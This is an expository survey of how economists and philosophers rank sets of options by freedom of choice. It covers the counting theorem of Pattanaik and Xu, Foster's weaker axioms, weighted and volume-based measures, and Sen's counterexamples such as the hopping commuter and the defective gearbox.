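# Ranking sets of options by freedom of choice and by variety

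## What it means to rank sets of options

An opportunity set, or menu, is a set of mutually exclusive options from which a person can choose exactly one. Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers have asked when one menu gives a person more freedom of choice than another. Some say the menu with more options does. Others look at how different the options are, or at how much they are worth wanting. The question matters in practice for the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which compares people by the lives open to them as well as by the lives they lead, and so needs a way to tell when one set of possible lives is larger or better than another. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this measurement problem the approach's main challenge.

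### Options, menus and rankings

An option is something a person can do or end up with. A menu is a set of options that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so the person ends up with exactly one of them. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, uses insurance as an example. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance faces the menu {buy insurance, skip insurance}. Someone who has to buy it faces {buy insurance}, which is still a menu even though it offers no choice.

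A freedom ranking is a relation between menus, where A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the two menus offer equal freedom, written A ∼ B; if not, A offers strictly more, written A ≻ B. Theorists nearly always want the relation to be reflexive (every menu offers at least as much freedom as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). A relation with both properties is a quasi-ordering, and it may leave some pairs unranked. For example, the rule that A ≽ B exactly when A contains everything in B places {tea, coffee} above {tea} but does not rank {tea, coffee} against {juice, water}. An ordering is a quasi-ordering that ranks every pair. The counting rule, under which a menu offers more freedom if and only if it has more options, is an ordering, and it ranks {tea, coffee} and {juice, water} as equal.

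Sets can be ranked for purposes unrelated to freedom, and the ranking depends heavily on who chooses from the set. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y} should compare for a person who prefers x to y.

| Who picks, and what matters | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A random device picks; the person weighs the chances | {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} |
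| A random device picks; the person looks only at the worst case | {x} ≻ {x, y} ∼ {y} |
| The person picks and cares only about the result | {x} ∼ {x, y} ≻ {y} |
| The person picks and also values having a choice | {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} |
| The person picks, and only freedom of choice counts | {x, y} ≻ {x} ∼ {y} |

In the first two rows, a bigger set can be worse. In Foster's extreme version, a mortal enemy chooses from the menu, so every added option is at best harmless. The literature on freedom of choice covers only the last three rows, where the person chooses for themselves.

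### The rule that only the best option counts

Standard economics takes the third row. Let R be the person's preference ordering over single options, and let max(A) be the best option in A according to R. The indirect-utility rule is then

A ≽ B if and only if max(A) R max(B).

If a utility function u represents the preferences, the value of a menu is the highest value of u among its options. For a diner who prefers fish to pasta and pasta to soup, {fish} ranks above {pasta, soup} and ties with {fish, pasta, soup}.

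In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps introduced an axiom that Barberà and colleagues call extension robustness: if A ≽ B, then A ∼ A ∪ B. In words, adding all the options from a menu that is no better leaves a menu's rank unchanged. An ordering of menus satisfies this axiom exactly when it is the indirect-utility rule for some preference ordering over options. The indirect-utility rule satisfies the axiom because if B's best option is no better than A's, then A's best option is still on top in A ∪ B. For the converse, we can call x at least as good as y when {x} ≽ {y}. Any menu can then be built by starting with its best option, x, and adding the others one at a time. Since {x} ≽ {y}, the axiom gives {x} ∼ {x, y}. Since {x, y} then also ranks at least as high as {z}, the axiom gives {x, y} ∼ {x, y, z}. Repeating this step shows that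 the full menu ranks equal to {x}. So anyone who wants a complete and transitive ranking but rejects the indirect-utility rule has to accept that adding the options from a menu that is no better can sometimes change a menu's rank.

Foster derives the rule differently, taking the person's preferences as given and not assuming that the ranking covers every pair of menus. The extension axiom makes one-option menus follow the person's preferences among the options. Under the composition axiom, if {a} offers at least as much as a menu B and at least as much as {d}, it offers at least as much as the two combined. Two milder conditions require that a second option never makes a one-option menu worse, and that adding the same new option to two ranked menus never strictly reverses their order or makes them unrankable. Composition and extension together imply that a menu's best option, taken alone,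 offers at least as much as the whole menu. The milder conditions imply that the whole menu offers at least as much as its best option alone. It follows that the ranking covers every pair. The counting rule violates composition, since {a} is level with {c} and with {d} but falls below {c, d}.

A consumer's budget set illustrates what the rule ignores. The set contains every bundle of goods that the consumer can afford at current prices. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that on the standard view, removing every bundle except the one the consumer was going to buy anyway leaves the consumer exactly as well off. Economists did not always think this way. Sen cites John Hicks's observation that in the tradition of Adam Smith, the efficiency of free markets was only a secondary argument for economic freedom, and that nineteenth-century economists gradually forgot the main one.

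Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one case, it is the only career open to her. In another, she chooses it from a broad array of plausible and desirable occupations. The indirect-utility rule ranks the two menus as equal. Many people feel that Jill has something in the second case that she lacks in the first. If they are right, the value of a menu must depend partly on the careers she doesn't choose.

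A defender of the rule might reply that the two Jills end up with different things. This reply is strongest in a case of Sen's that Gustafsson discusses, in which two people starve, one because there is no alternative and the other out of religious conviction, with the option of eating. Perhaps the second person's outcome is fasting, which is different from starving, so a rule based only on outcomes can distinguish the two cases. But it is fasting because the person could have eaten. As Gustafsson notes, the redescription puts information about the unchosen option inside the chosen one, and the evaluation still depends on that information.

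### Why options that nobody picks might matter

The least radical reason to value extra options is that people do not know what they will want. Suppose Jill must decide now which careers to keep open and will choose one later. She leans towards teaching but thinks she may come to prefer engineering, or that one of the two may become unavailable. A menu with both protects her in both cases. Kreps built a formal theory on this idea, which still ties the value of a menu to preferences, though to future ones. If Jill's tastes were settled and known, and her favourite career were certain to stay open, the extra options would be worth nothing.

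Barberà and colleagues trace two further reasons to John Stuart Mill. One is that a diverse society is good in itself, and letting people choose for themselves is an effective way to get one over the long run. This argument is about whole populations, and it helps little in ranking two menus for one person, since an option adds to a society's diversity only if somebody eventually chooses it.

Mill's other argument is that weighing alternatives exercises and develops a person's faculties, as practice develops a skill. This requires options that take some thought to compare, since picking between a good apple and a rotten one exercises nobody's judgement. The economist Robert Sugden concluded that, on this view of why choice matters, a larger and better menu can be less valuable. If someone has three options and none is obviously better than the others, choosing takes thought. If a fourth is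 added that is plainly better than all three, the person is better off and has more to choose from, but no longer has anything to think about.

Robert Nozick's reason for valuing freedom of choice is that it lets people shape their own lives. When a person shapes his life by an overall plan, Nozick wrote, this "is his way of giving meaning to his life". If others make his important decisions, he has no such plan to carry out. Barberà and colleagues count this as the only reason on their list that gives freedom intrinsic value; under the others, it is a means to utility, diversity or personal development. One could object that in Nozick's argument choosing is still a means to a meaningful life. The natural answer is that shaping one's own life is part of what makes it meaningful.

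One can also reject the indirect-utility rule and still believe that only well-being matters. Economic models describe options in little detail, for instance as bundles of goods, and the utility a person gets from a bundle may be only one part of their well-being. The other options on the menu can then carry information about the parts the model left out.

### How much freedom, and what it is worth

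These views all concern why freedom is worth having, which is a separate question from how much freedom a menu offers. Barberà and colleagues credit the philosopher Martin van Hees with this distinction. Gustafsson is willing to grant that the menu {get free insurance, buy the same insurance} offers more freedom of choice, in some trivial sense, than {get free insurance}. But he denies that the additional freedom has any value of its own, because nobody could rationally choose the added option.

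Sen warns against the opposite mistake, which is to infer, as people often do, that a person's freedom has not changed because a change in the menu leaves her choice the same. The second Jill has more freedom than the first, even though she may be no better off. Sen distinguishes three assessments: how much freedom there is, what it contributes to the person's own well-being, and what weight it should have when judging social arrangements and actions.

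Distinguishing the amount of freedom a menu offers from the menu's value clears up some apparent disagreements. The indirect-utility rule looks very odd as a measure of the amount of freedom, because it can give the highest ranking to a menu with a single item. But it is hard to fault as a measure of what a menu is worth to someone with fixed tastes who cares only about the result. Some writers use the phrase "effective freedom" for freedom that has value, but this doesn't resolve anything until they say what the value consists of.

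### Opportunity and process

Sen also distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom (what a person can achieve) from the process aspect (whether the person's own decisions bring it about, through fair procedures). *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (Sen 2004) illustrates the distinction with Rima, who has decided to go out for the evening. If self-appointed guardians of morals force her to stay at home, they violate both aspects of her freedom. If they order her to go out, she does what she wanted to do, but they still violate her freedom, mainly in its process aspect.

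The order to go out shrinks Rima's menu from {go out, stay in} to {go out}, and Sen allows that a plausible account of opportunity can include this loss. But the menu does not record that somebody gave an order. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives an example in which equalising opportunity conflicts with fair process. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so a policy that aimed only to equalise the opportunity to live long could give men more medical attention than women for the same illnesses. Most people would find that unfair, but a description of the two groups' opportunities would not explain why.

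Foster uses the example of Jill again to distinguish the ways a process can go wrong. Society might remove engineering from her options as unsuitable for women, a village chieftain might pressure her into wanting something else, or an official might choose for her. Rankings of sets of options assume these problems away and measure only how good a set is, given that it occurs naturally and the person chooses freely from it.

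### What the framework takes for granted

As the first of Jill's misfortunes shows, a menu lists the available options but not why others are missing. Barberà and colleagues imagine a set of careers that does not include professional football. The person may have a physical handicap that rules football out, or may be black in a state that bars black players. The menu is the same in both cases, so every ranking of menus treats them alike, although one can reasonably hold that the ban takes away more freedom. Philosophers who defend negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, would insist on the difference. Sen, who defends positive freedom, understood as what a person can actually do or be, agrees that a deliberate violation may deserve special attention even when the person's overall opportunities are much the same.

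The framework also assumes that the person always gets the option he or she chooses. The economist Walter Bossert raised this point against the counting rule. It matters most for menus that include dangerous options, because a bad option is harmless only if nobody can get it by accident.

It is also not always obvious what the menu is. The same situation may fit both {get insurance, skip insurance} and {buy insurance, get free insurance, skip insurance}, and a ranking that responds to the number of options will treat the two descriptions differently. Gustafsson suggests giving the situation the value of whichever description offers the most valuable freedom of choice. The menu is even harder to identify when it depends on other people's choices. When two people can trade goods, what either can obtain depends on what the other will accept. Each can be sure only of the bundle they already have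 and of bundles that contain no more of any good. On a strict reading, those bundles are the whole menu, which leaves out everything the two might gain by trading.

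## Counting the options

If a menu's best option does not determine how much freedom the menu offers, a natural alternative is to count the options. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a version of this in *How Free* (1983), which opens with comparisons that people make readily but would struggle to defend, such as the claim that a poor Appalachian farmer has more liberty than someone in a comfortable prison. As Barberà and colleagues describe it, Steiner's measure starts from a finite list of actions. If a person is free to do n of them and not free to do the other n̄, their freedom is n/(n + n̄). Someone who is free to do 12 of 20 listed actions scores 0.6.

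The ratio ranks people the same way as a count of their free actions if everyone has the same list, but the two rankings can differ if the lists differ. Martin van Hees studied three rules that compare what a person is technically able to do with what other people permit. The first counts the permitted options, the second counts the forbidden ones and treats fewer as more freedom, and the third takes the permitted options as a share of everything the person is able to do. Suppose the state permits 8 of the 10 things that someone is able to do. New technology then makes five more things possible, and the state bans one of them, leaving 12 permitted options and 3 forbidden ones. The person is now freer by the first rule, less free by the second, and equally free by the third, because the share is still 0.8.

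Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets a high standard for a measure of freedom, requiring the order of the numbers, the differences between them and their ratios all to correspond to facts about how free people are. Steiner's index can be read in all three ways. For example, a score of 0.6 can be read as twice as much freedom as a score of 0.3. A freedom ranking gives only the order, which makes it less informative but easier to defend.

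### Three axioms

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived the counting rule from three axioms. With |A| for the number of options in A, the rule is

A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|.

The options come from a finite set X, and every non-empty subset of X is a menu.

Indifference between no-choice situations is an axiom about menus with a single option. For all options x and y,

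{x} ∼ {y}.

The argument for the axiom is that a person with one option has no choice, and therefore no freedom of choice, however good or bad the option is. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had introduced the same axiom in 1982 as the "principle of no choice", in a paper that also contains an impossibility theorem about the value of choice. According to Barberà and colleagues, Pattanaik and Xu did not know of this earlier work. The axiom is incompatible with the indirect-utility rule unless the person is indifferent between all options, because that rule ranks one-option menus by how much the person likes the option.

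Strict monotonicity compares one option with two. For all distinct x and y,

{x, y} ≻ {x}.

Adding y to a set that contains only x creates a choice where there was none. The axiom applies to every y, including options that nobody would pick.

Independence extends these comparisons to larger menus. For all menus A and B, and any option x that is in neither of them,

A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

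The idea is that a new option adds the same amount of freedom to any menu, so adding it to two menus does not change how they rank against each other. If {tea, coffee} offers at least as much freedom as {juice}, then {tea, coffee, water} offers at least as much as {juice, water}, and the converse also holds. This is a strong requirement because it rules out an option adding more freedom to some menus than to others.

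### Why the axioms lead to counting

Suppose, for example, that there are four options, a, b, c and d. The no-choice axiom gives {a} ∼ {c}. Since b is in neither menu, independence lets us add it to both, which gives {a, b} ∼ {b, c}. The no-choice axiom also gives {b} ∼ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ∼ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ∼ {c, d}. The two menus must therefore offer equal freedom, even though they share no options and we know nothing about what the options are.

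The same steps rank the other menus. Starting from {a} ∼ {d} and adding b and then c gives {a, b, c} ∼ {b, c, d}, and similar chains connect all the three-option menus. For menus of different sizes, adding c to both sides of {a, b} ≻ {a} gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. The preference stays strict because independence also applies when a shared option is removed. If {a, c} offered at least as much as {a, b, c}, then removing c from both would mean that {a} offered at least as much as {a, b}. Adding d gives {a, b, c, d} ≻ {a, c, d}. The fifteen possible menus therefore fall into four levels according to their size.

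The general proof has two parts. The first shows by induction that menus of the same size tie. One-option menus tie by the no-choice axiom. Suppose that all menus with n options tie, and let A and B have n + 1 options each.

- If A and B share an option, set it aside. What remains of each menu has n options, so the remainders tie. Independence lets us put the shared option back, and A ∼ B.
- If A and B share nothing, form a menu M by taking B and replacing one of its options with an option from A. M has an option in common with A, and at least one in common with B, so A ∼ M and M ∼ B. By transitivity, A ∼ B.

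In the four-option example, {b, c} played the part of M.

The second part shows that a larger menu always offers more freedom. Suppose A has more options than B. Choose a part F of A that has as many options as B, so that F ∼ B. Take f in F, and g in A but not in F. Strict monotonicity gives {f, g} ≻ {f}, and adding the rest of F to both sides gives F ∪ {g} ≻ F. The same argument works for each further option in A, so A ≻ F and therefore A ≻ B. Conversely, the counting rule satisfies all three axioms, since adding one new option to each of two menus does not change which is larger.

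Together, the axioms imply that the ranking is complete, meaning that it covers every pair of menus, although no single axiom requires this. The proof that Barberà and colleagues give uses transitivity as its only background assumption. Ranking menus by inclusion, which leaves {tea, coffee} and {juice, water} unranked, satisfies both strict monotonicity and independence. But someone who accepts those two axioms and also agrees that {tea}, {coffee}, {juice} and {water} offer equal freedom must treat the two pairs as comparable.

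Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". The theorem is interesting partly because it shows that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to this principle. Anyone who finds the rule too crude has to reject transitivity or at least one of the axioms.

### Which axiom is responsible

Strict monotonicity is an obvious axiom to question, since it implies that even a worthless second option increases freedom. Foster replaces it with the weaker requirement that {x, y} ≽ {x}. This admits only one more ranking, total indifference, which gives every menu the same amount of freedom. The other two axioms imply that all one-option menus tie, and that all two-option menus tie. So if any two-option menu ranks above a one-option menu, every two-option menu ranks above every one-option menu, and the original theorem applies. If they tie, independence implies that menus of every size tie.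 Even if we assume only that one-option and two-option menus are comparable, the one further possibility is the reverse of the counting rule, where more options mean less freedom.

Foster also weakens independence. He keeps the requirement that A ≽ B implies A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, but drops the converse. The converse is doubtful because a diner who likes lobster best may find {lobster, fish} and {lobster, soup} equally good, yet prefer fish alone to soup alone. The difference between fish and soup matters only when lobster is off both menus. The indirect-utility rule violates independence in this way.

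With the no-choice axiom, weak monotonicity and half of independence, the rankings that remain are those that count options up to a ceiling k:

A ≽ B if and only if min(|A|, k) ≥ min(|B|, k).

If options count only up to a limit of k = 3, a menu with three options offers more freedom than a menu with two, but menus with three, four and forty options all offer the same freedom. Setting k = 1 ranks all menus equally, and setting k to the size of X gives ordinary counting. Someone who values choice but sees no gain in a fortieth breakfast cereal may well prefer a k between these extremes.

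The proof reuses the earlier argument that menus of the same size tie, which still works because it only adds options to menus that already tie. Weak monotonicity and half of independence together ensure that extra options never lower a menu's rank. Let k be the smallest size at which a menu ties with X. All menus with at least k options then tie. Below k, every extra option must raise the rank. Otherwise, menus with m and m + 1 options would tie for some m below k. Adding options to both would then make menus with k − 1 and k options tie, so k would not be the smallest such size.

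If the no-choice axiom stays in place, the possibilities are as follows.

| Independence | Freedom of {x, y} compared with {x} | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | More | Counting |
| Both halves | At least as much | Counting or total indifference |
| Adding options only | More | Counting up to a ceiling of 2 or more |
| Adding options only | At least as much | Counting up to any ceiling, or total indifference |

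All of these rankings depend only on a menu's size. If we drop the no-choice axiom instead and keep the other two at full strength, many other rankings become possible. One is inclusion. Another gives each option a positive weight and adds up the weights. If coffee has a weight of 3 and tea and juice have a weight of 1 each, {coffee} ranks above {tea, juice}. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the key to the theorem.

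By itself, the axiom applies only to people who have no choice. Combined with independence, or even with just the half of independence that Foster keeps, it implies that replacing any option on any menu with any option not already on it leaves freedom unchanged. It is hard to see how the observation that a person with one option has no choice could support such a sweeping claim.

Foster reads the theorem as a result about measuring freedom with very little information. If we know only that the options are different, we can do little but count them, and complaining that the measure ignores their quality makes little sense. But we often know what the person prefers, and Foster thinks that defenders of the no-choice axiom then need to explain why we should ignore those preferences. They can reply that the axiom concerns the amount of choice, not its value.

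Foster's diagnosis also depends on the half of independence that he treats as uncontroversial. Someone can reject that half and keep the no-choice axiom by holding that {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom but {train, red car} offers more than {blue car, red car}.

### Giving options different weights

Foster shows how close the theorem is to standard results about adding things up. Each menu can be written as a row of zeros and ones, with an entry for each possible option. If the options are a, b and c, then {a, c} becomes (1, 0, 1). The counting rule adds up the entries, and the no-choice axiom makes every entry count equally. Without that axiom, the natural generalisation is to give each option x a weight w(x) and compare menus by their total weight. Foster suggests this total as a measure of a menu's aggregate desirability, and also raises the possibility of entries between 0 and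 1 for options that belong to a menu only to some degree.

He asks whether such weights exist for every complete ordering that satisfies monotonicity and independence. With five or more options, they do not always exist. The counterexample comes from a 1959 paper on probability by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Suppose the options a, b, c, d and e have weights 3.9, 0.9, 2, 2.9 and 6, and menus are ranked by total weight. Then {c, e}, with a total of 8, ranks just above {a, b, d}, with 7.7, and no other menu falls between them. Swapping these two menus and leaving the rest of the ranking unchanged gives an ordering that still satisfies independence, because the two menus share no option that could be removed, and together they contain all five options, so none can be added.

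But no weights can reproduce the new ordering. It ranks {a} above {b, d}, {c, d} above {a, b}, and {b, e} above {a, d}. Writing each option's letter for its weight and adding up these comparisons, we would need

a + b + c + d + e > 2a + 2b + 2d,

and therefore c + e > a + b + d. That puts {c, e} back above {a, b, d}.

Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (1996), in *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, found a way to exclude such orderings by considering several people at once. Resources are scarce, so only a limited number of people can have any given option on their menus. Everyone's menu is ranked by the same complete ordering, and every enlargement of a menu increases freedom. The scarcity axiom then requires that merely reallocating options among people can never give all of them more freedom. Under these assumptions, there are weights such that

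A ≽ B if and only if the weights in A add up to at least as much as the weights in B.

The five-option example shows what the scarcity axiom excludes. Suppose four people have the menus {b, d}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {c, e}. We collect all the options and hand them out again as {a}, {c, d}, {b, e} and {a, b, d}. There are still two each of a, b and d and one each of c and e, but according to the altered ordering, all four people now have more freedom. This could not happen if freedom were a sum of weights, because the total across the four people would not change.

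The scarcity axiom is open to question. Suppose one person has two similar coats to choose from and another has two similar novels. If they trade a coat for a novel, both plausibly end up with more choice, but no assignment of weights allows that. The theorem also doesn't specify how to set the weights. They could reflect how important the options are, or they could all be equal, which brings back the counting rule.

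Some economists have also arrived at plain counting by comparing people's options. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Laurence Kranich in which four axioms about equality between two people's menus imply that only the difference in the number of options matters. Under one axiom, removing options that both people have leaves the degree of equality unchanged. On this measure, two people with 1 and 3 options are as unequal as two people with 101 and 103. Efe Ok asked which freedom rankings could support a counterpart to the idea that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. Under Ok's conditions, only the counting rule could. Barberà and colleagues find those conditions very appealing, so they regard the result as discouraging for the measurement of unequal opportunity.

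### Menus with infinitely many options

Many menus in economics are infinite, and comparing the sizes of infinite sets does not help to rank them. A consumer who can buy any quantities of bread and milk within a fixed income can afford infinitely many bundles. Suppose the consumer's income falls by half. Halving the quantities in each bundle matches the bundles in the old budget set one-to-one with those in the new set. By the usual mathematical standard, the two sets have the same number of options, even though the new set is only part of the old one.

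The usual substitute for counting is volume, or area when there are two goods. With income m and prices p₁ and p₂, the budget set is a triangle with area m²/(2p₁p₂). If income is 100 and the prices are 10 for bread and 5 for milk, the consumer can buy at most 10 units of bread or 20 of milk, and the area is 100. Halving the income reduces the area to 25.

Pattanaik and Xu's *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (2000) extended the axiomatic approach to menus that are closed and bounded regions of this kind. Barberà and colleagues report that four of the paper's axioms guarantee a numerical measure under which the values of non-overlapping pieces add up, as the sizes of non-overlapping finite menus do. Volume is one measure that satisfies the axioms. All one-option menus tie under it, since a single point has no volume. But two points have no volume either, so a two-option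 menu ties with a one-option menu, and strict monotonicity fails. Volume can therefore replace counting for infinite menus, but it does not include the counting rule as a special case.

*On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice* (Xu, 2004) derives the volume ranking for ordinary budget sets from three axioms. Under symmetry, exchanging the roles of the goods does not affect freedom. Under monotonicity, a budget set offers more freedom than a smaller one inside it. Under invariance of scaling effects, changing the units for any good, such as measuring milk in pints instead of litres, does not change the ranking.

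The two-good case shows why these axioms rank budget sets by area. Let (s, t) stand for the budget set that allows at most s units of bread alone or t units of milk alone. Symmetry gives (2, 1) ∼ (1, 2). Multiplying the bread quantities by 5 and the milk quantities by 20 gives (10, 20) ∼ (5, 40), and both sets have an area of 100. The same method works for any (s, t) and (s′, t′) with equal areas (st = s′t′). Let r = s/s′. Symmetry gives (r, 1) ∼ (1, r), and multiplying bread by s′ and milk by t turns this into (s, t) ∼ (s′, t′). If one budget set has a larger area than another, shrinking it until the areas match gives a set that ties with the other, so by monotonicity the original offers more freedom.

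Symmetry is the easiest of these axioms to question. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, point out that people may care more about one dimension of their lives than another. Someone who cares much more about health than about mobility would not regard a menu with good prospects for health and poor ones for mobility as equal to one with the reverse. One can reply, as with the no-choice axiom, that volume measures the amount of freedom, not its value. But the proof shows that symmetry implies a lot once the choice of units makes no difference, because it then has to hold between bread and milk whatever units we use for each.

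Serge-Christophe Kolm, in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, disputes "one and a half" of Xu's axioms and proposes measuring distance along a ray from the origin. This means choosing a basket with fixed proportions of the goods and counting how many the consumer can afford. If a basket holds one unit of bread and one of milk, a consumer with an income of 100 can afford about 6.7 baskets at prices of 10 and 5. At prices of 20 and 2.5, the area of the budget set is still 100, but the consumer can afford only about 4.4 baskets. The ranking depends on the basket. If it holds one unit of bread and ten of milk, the consumer can afford more baskets at the second prices than at the first, about 2.2 against 1.7.

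Volume is harder to defend for menus other than ordinary budget sets. In *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, Vannucci and Savaglio (2009) characterise the volume ranking for finite unions of convex regions, which include non-linear budget sets. They find that the ranking is justified as a freedom ranking only under "quite unusual conditions", and suggest that this may help explain why welfare economists have ignored it.

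Fayard and colleagues illustrate one of the difficulties with an example. They assume that a person who can reach certain levels of health and mobility can also reach any lower levels, and they measure the whole region of reachable levels. An option that scores 1 on both dimensions then covers a square with an area of 1. Adding an option that scores 2 for health and 0 for mobility adds only a line, which has no area, even though the person can now reach a higher level of health. They propose a weighted volume, in which each point in the region counts according to how much the person values it. This answers their objection to symmetry, but the line still adds nothing to the measure. They accept this result and require freedom to increase only when a new option adds a region with its own volume.

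## Cases that counting gets wrong

According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility theorem rather than a defence of counting, and thought that at least one of its axioms had to be rejected. Each of the three axioms has a well-known counterexample.

| Menus | Counting rule | Common judgement | Axiom in question |
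|---|---|---|---|
| {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} | Equal | Train and car offer more | Independence |
| {walk home} and {hop home} | Equal | Walking offers more | Indifference between no-choice situations |
| {sound car, defective car} and {sound car} | Two cars offer more | Equal | Strict monotonicity |

### The train and the two cars

The first row is Pattanaik and Xu's own example. The no-choice axiom gives {train} ∼ {blue car}. The red car is on neither menu, so by independence we can add it to both and get {train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}. Yet someone who can go by train or by car seems to have more freedom than someone who can only pick the colour of the car. With more colours, the counting rule even ranks three cars that differ only in colour above a car and a train.

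Independence conflicts with judgements about variety even without the no-choice axiom. Suppose the trains also come in two colours. If variety matters, {blue train, red car} offers more than {blue car, red car}. Independence lets us remove the red car from both, so {blue train} ≻ {blue car}. But {blue car, red train} also offers more than {blue train, red train}, and removing the red train gives {blue car} ≻ {blue train}, a contradiction. Anyone who accepts both judgements about variety therefore has to reject independence.

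Foster defends the half of independence that covers adding options but not removing them. Keeping only this half does not help if {blue train} and {blue car} are comparable. Suppose the blue train offers at least as much freedom as the blue car. Adding the red train to both menus then implies that two trains offer at least as much freedom as a car and a train. If instead the blue car offers at least as much freedom as the blue train, adding the red car to both implies that two cars offer at least as much as a train and a car.

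What the example proves also depends on how much the red car adds. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) treats the two cars as alike in every relevant way, so the red car should add nothing. In that case {blue car, red car} ties with {blue car}, and strict monotonicity fails as well. Someone who thinks that choosing a colour is a small freedom can keep strict monotonicity and reject only independence.

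### Walking home and hopping home

In Sen's example against the no-choice axiom, a person can get home from work only by walking in one situation and only by hopping on one leg in the other. Each menu has a single option, so the axiom implies that they offer equal freedom. Sen found this implausible, because only the walker can do what they would want to do anyway.

Puppe (1995), in *Freedom of choice and rational decisions*, adopts the general condition that Sen drew from such cases: if a person strictly prefers x to y, then {x} ≻ {y}. Puppe notes that comparisons between single options conflict with counting only when the preference is strict. If the person is indifferent between x and y, it is natural on either view to rank {x} and {y} as equal in freedom.

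Cote takes the opposite view, that the no-choice axiom "commands a Moorean certainty". The phrase refers to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that we are more certain of some plain facts, such as having two hands, than of any argument against them. Cote holds that two people who each have no choice are equally unfree, and that a theory that denies this is mistaken.

Cote accepts that this conviction conflicts with the view, held by some philosophers, that a person's freedom depends partly on how much other people prevent them from doing. Suppose two people have one option each, but others forbid the first person four further actions and the second person nine. Their scores on Steiner's ratio are 0.2 and 0.1, but under the no-choice axiom they are equally free. One could take this as an argument against the axiom, but Cote takes it as an argument against measures that depend on the number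 of forbidden actions.

The hopping case is convincing if freedom means the opportunity to live as one has reason to want, which is what the capability approach tries to measure. The walker clearly has more of this opportunity, but it is much less clear that the walker has more choice. Some of the disagreement about the axiom is therefore about whether a freedom ranking should measure opportunity of this kind or choice.

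### The defective gearbox

In another of Sen's examples, which Cote reports, a buyer is hesitating between several cars when the dealer offers one more, identical to one of them except for a defective gearbox. Sen says that this does not increase the buyer's freedom. Strict monotonicity implies that adding the defective car does increase it if there was only one sound car before. Sen makes the same point about a person who can choose between several interesting lives and then gains the option of being beheaded at dawn.

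The defective car is both worse than a car already on the menu and very similar to it, so either fact could explain why it adds nothing. The beheading is unlike anything else on the menu, so a measure based only on variety would count it as a large gain in freedom. Sen's judgement that it adds nothing must therefore rest on how bad it is. The red car's only fault is that it is so similar to the blue one. To agree with all these judgements, a ranking has to depend on both how different the options are and how much they are worth. The weighted volume that Fayard and colleagues propose is meant to combine the two. They argue that diversity is a better indicator of freedom than quantity, since a menu with infinitely many options can be equivalent to one with three.

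It is tempting to deal with the gearbox by weakening strict monotonicity as Foster does, so that a second option need not increase freedom. On its own, this leads to a strange result:

- Sen's judgement is that {sound car} ∼ {sound car, defective car}.
- The no-choice axiom gives {defective car} ∼ {sound car}.
- By transitivity, {defective car} ∼ {sound car, defective car}.

So a buyer who could get only a broken car gains no freedom when a sound one becomes available. If we also keep Foster's half of independence, the only rankings left are those that count options up to a ceiling. Because the second car adds no freedom, the ceiling must be one, and all menus tie.

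Sen can avoid this result by rejecting the no-choice axiom, as he does anyway because of the hopping case. Someone who keeps the axiom could accept the result and say that a buyer with only one car worth having has no real choice. They would then have to give up even the weaker half of independence to avoid a tie between all menus. They could instead reject Sen's judgement and say, as Gustafsson does of paying for free insurance, that the defective car increases the buyer's freedom by an amount that is worth nothing.

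### What Pattanaik and Xu blamed, and what Sen blamed

Pattanaik and Xu's diagnosis, as van Hees presents it, can be set out as follows.

1. The three axioms together imply the counting rule.
2. The counting rule says that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} offer equal freedom.
3. In fact {train, red car} offers more, because a train and a car differ more than two cars do.
4. So at least one of the axioms is wrong.
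5. Independence is the one that ignores differences between options, since it treats the red car as the same addition to either menu.
6. So theorists should drop or weaken independence.

The argument leaves out the traveller's preferences, and Sen sees this omission as the real fault. His *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990) was a reply to Pattanaik and Xu in the same special issue of the journal that published their paper.

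1. Freedom matters because it gives people the opportunity to live in ways that they value.
2. So how much freedom a menu offers depends partly on what the person thinks of the options.
3. The three axioms apply in the same way to all options, however good or bad.
4. So a ranking that follows from them will go wrong, and replacing independence with another axiom that ignores preferences will not put it right.

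Sen's diagnosis fits the hopping and gearbox cases well, but the train and the cars less well. Puppe states the condition that replacing an option with one the person likes at least as much never reduces freedom, and shows that it is equivalent to part of a condition Sen had proposed. Under this condition, if a traveller likes the blue car at least as much as the train, {blue car, red car} offers at least as much freedom as {train, red car}. If the traveller is indifferent between the train and the blue car, the two menus tie, as they do under the counting rule. Taking account of one person's settled preferences can therefore lead to the same judgement that made counting look naive. The two trains cause a further difficulty, because no ranking of single options can reconcile independence with a concern for variety.

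Puppe defends the condition by attributing much of the appeal of the intuition about the train to uncertainty about future preferences. A traveller who may come to dislike driving is more likely to find something acceptable on a menu that includes the train. Puppe doubts that variety would matter for freedom in its own right if there were no uncertainty. If this is correct, the third step of Pattanaik and Xu's argument is much weaker than it looks. Puppe's explanation is hard to test, though, since few of us can easily imagine a traveller whose tastes could never change.

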